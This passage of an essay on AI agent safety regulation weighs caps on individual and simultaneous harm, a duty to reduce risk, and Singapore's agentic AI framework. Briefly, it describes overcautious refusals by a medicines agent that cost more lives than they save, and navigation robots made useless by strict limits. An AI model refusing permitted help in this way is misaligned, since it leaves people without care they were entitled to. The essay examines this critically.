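The evidence of shared failures is a good reason to limit how many people one fault can harm. Part of such a limit is easy to check, because a regulator can see whether a company sends an update to 1,000 people or 10 million on the first day, even if nobody can estimate the chance that the update is faulty.

One objection is that caution delays benefits. If an update would prevent 500 deaths a year in Deployment A, each week of delay leads to nearly 10 more deaths. Urgent fixes may therefore need a shorter test before release, with closer supervision to compensate.

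Using different models for different users could also limit shared failures. This would help if the models failed for unrelated reasons, but Järviniemi and colleagues' results suggest that models from different developers can have the same weakness. If the second model was also less accurate, its everyday mistakes could cause more deaths than the variety prevented.

The limit must also allow some risk. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. Taken literally, this would rule out Deployment A, where one misread label can kill one person. A cap that starts at a larger number of deaths avoids this, but it does not limit the scattered deaths in Deployment A or the concentrated risk in Deployment B.

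### Combining caps with a duty to reduce risk

Using both caps would rule out Deployments B and C in their present form. The company would then have a duty to reduce any remaining risk, including the 1,000 deaths in Deployment A, as far as is reasonably practicable. This combination deals with the main weakness of each cap, and it would require the company to adopt a cheap safeguard even if it had met every limit.

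To meet the combined criteria, the company would need evidence about typical tasks, vulnerable groups and shared faults, as well as a record of the safeguards it had considered. A large company could afford this more easily than a small one, so the rules might reduce competition. Regulators could ask for less evidence about agents that cannot do anything irreversible, or that serve only a few people.

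Stricter limits can also make a system useless without making it safe, as happened to the navigation robots in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. When this happens in training, the company should consider other safeguards, such as a pharmacist's approval, before raising the penalty on harm again.

The duty would need one change to suit agents. In British practice, an operator cannot cite wider benefits as a reason to omit a safeguard. But when the safeguard is a refusal, the harm to people who lose the agent's help should count against it. If refusing a type of request prevents 10 deaths from the agent's mistakes but causes 30 from missed treatment, the refusal has not reduced the risk to patients.

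The numbers would also need public debate, because limits for nuclear plants and chemical sites do not automatically suit a service that people choose and may benefit from every day. Even so, the combination is the best of the four options, because the average alone misses the problems in Deployments B and C, and each cap alone misses one of them.

### Singapore's guidance and shared responsibility

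Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it in May with guidance on multi-agent systems and third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

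IMDA's framework for agentic AI is closest to the duty to reduce risk. According to LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the updated version, an organisation should multiply likelihood by impact, weigh the result against the benefit, add safeguards, and formally accept the risk that remains. The organisation sets its own risk tolerance. Since Deployments A, B and C have the same number of expected deaths, a company could give all three the same score.

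However, many of the recommended safeguards would help with Deployment C. They include gradual release, ways to take agents offline, limits on the damage a malfunction can do, and tests of how agents behave as a group. The framework also recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making a payment. This protects people from harms other than death without anyone having to put a value on those harms.

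Approval is expensive at scale. If 1% of the medicines agent's 10 billion yearly tasks needed a one-minute check, the company would need about 1,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewers might also start approving requests without reading them, so the framework suggests watching for those who rarely reject anything or decide unusually fast.

The framework is less specific about people in the kidney patients' position. It recommends testing on varied data and checking for biased actions, but a company could do both without limiting any one person's risk.

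Responsibility is harder to assign when several firms supply one agent. One firm might develop the model, another might build the medicines service on it, and a third might run the pharmacy software. If each allowed itself to add a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 per user, the total would be about 3 in 10,000. Singapore's framework recommends setting out each firm's obligations in contracts, which could divide a single risk limit among the firms.

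Contracts between pairs of firms are less useful against shared failures. Suppose ten companies with a million users each rely on the same model, and a bad update kills 1% of those users. Each company would see 10,000 deaths among its users, but the total would be 100,000. Only the model's developer is likely to know how many services depend on it, and only the developer can roll out the update in stages across all of them. The developer should therefore be responsible for the cap on simultaneous harm from its updates. The company that deals with users is better placed to meet the cap on individual risk, because it knows what they use the agent for and which of them are vulnerable.
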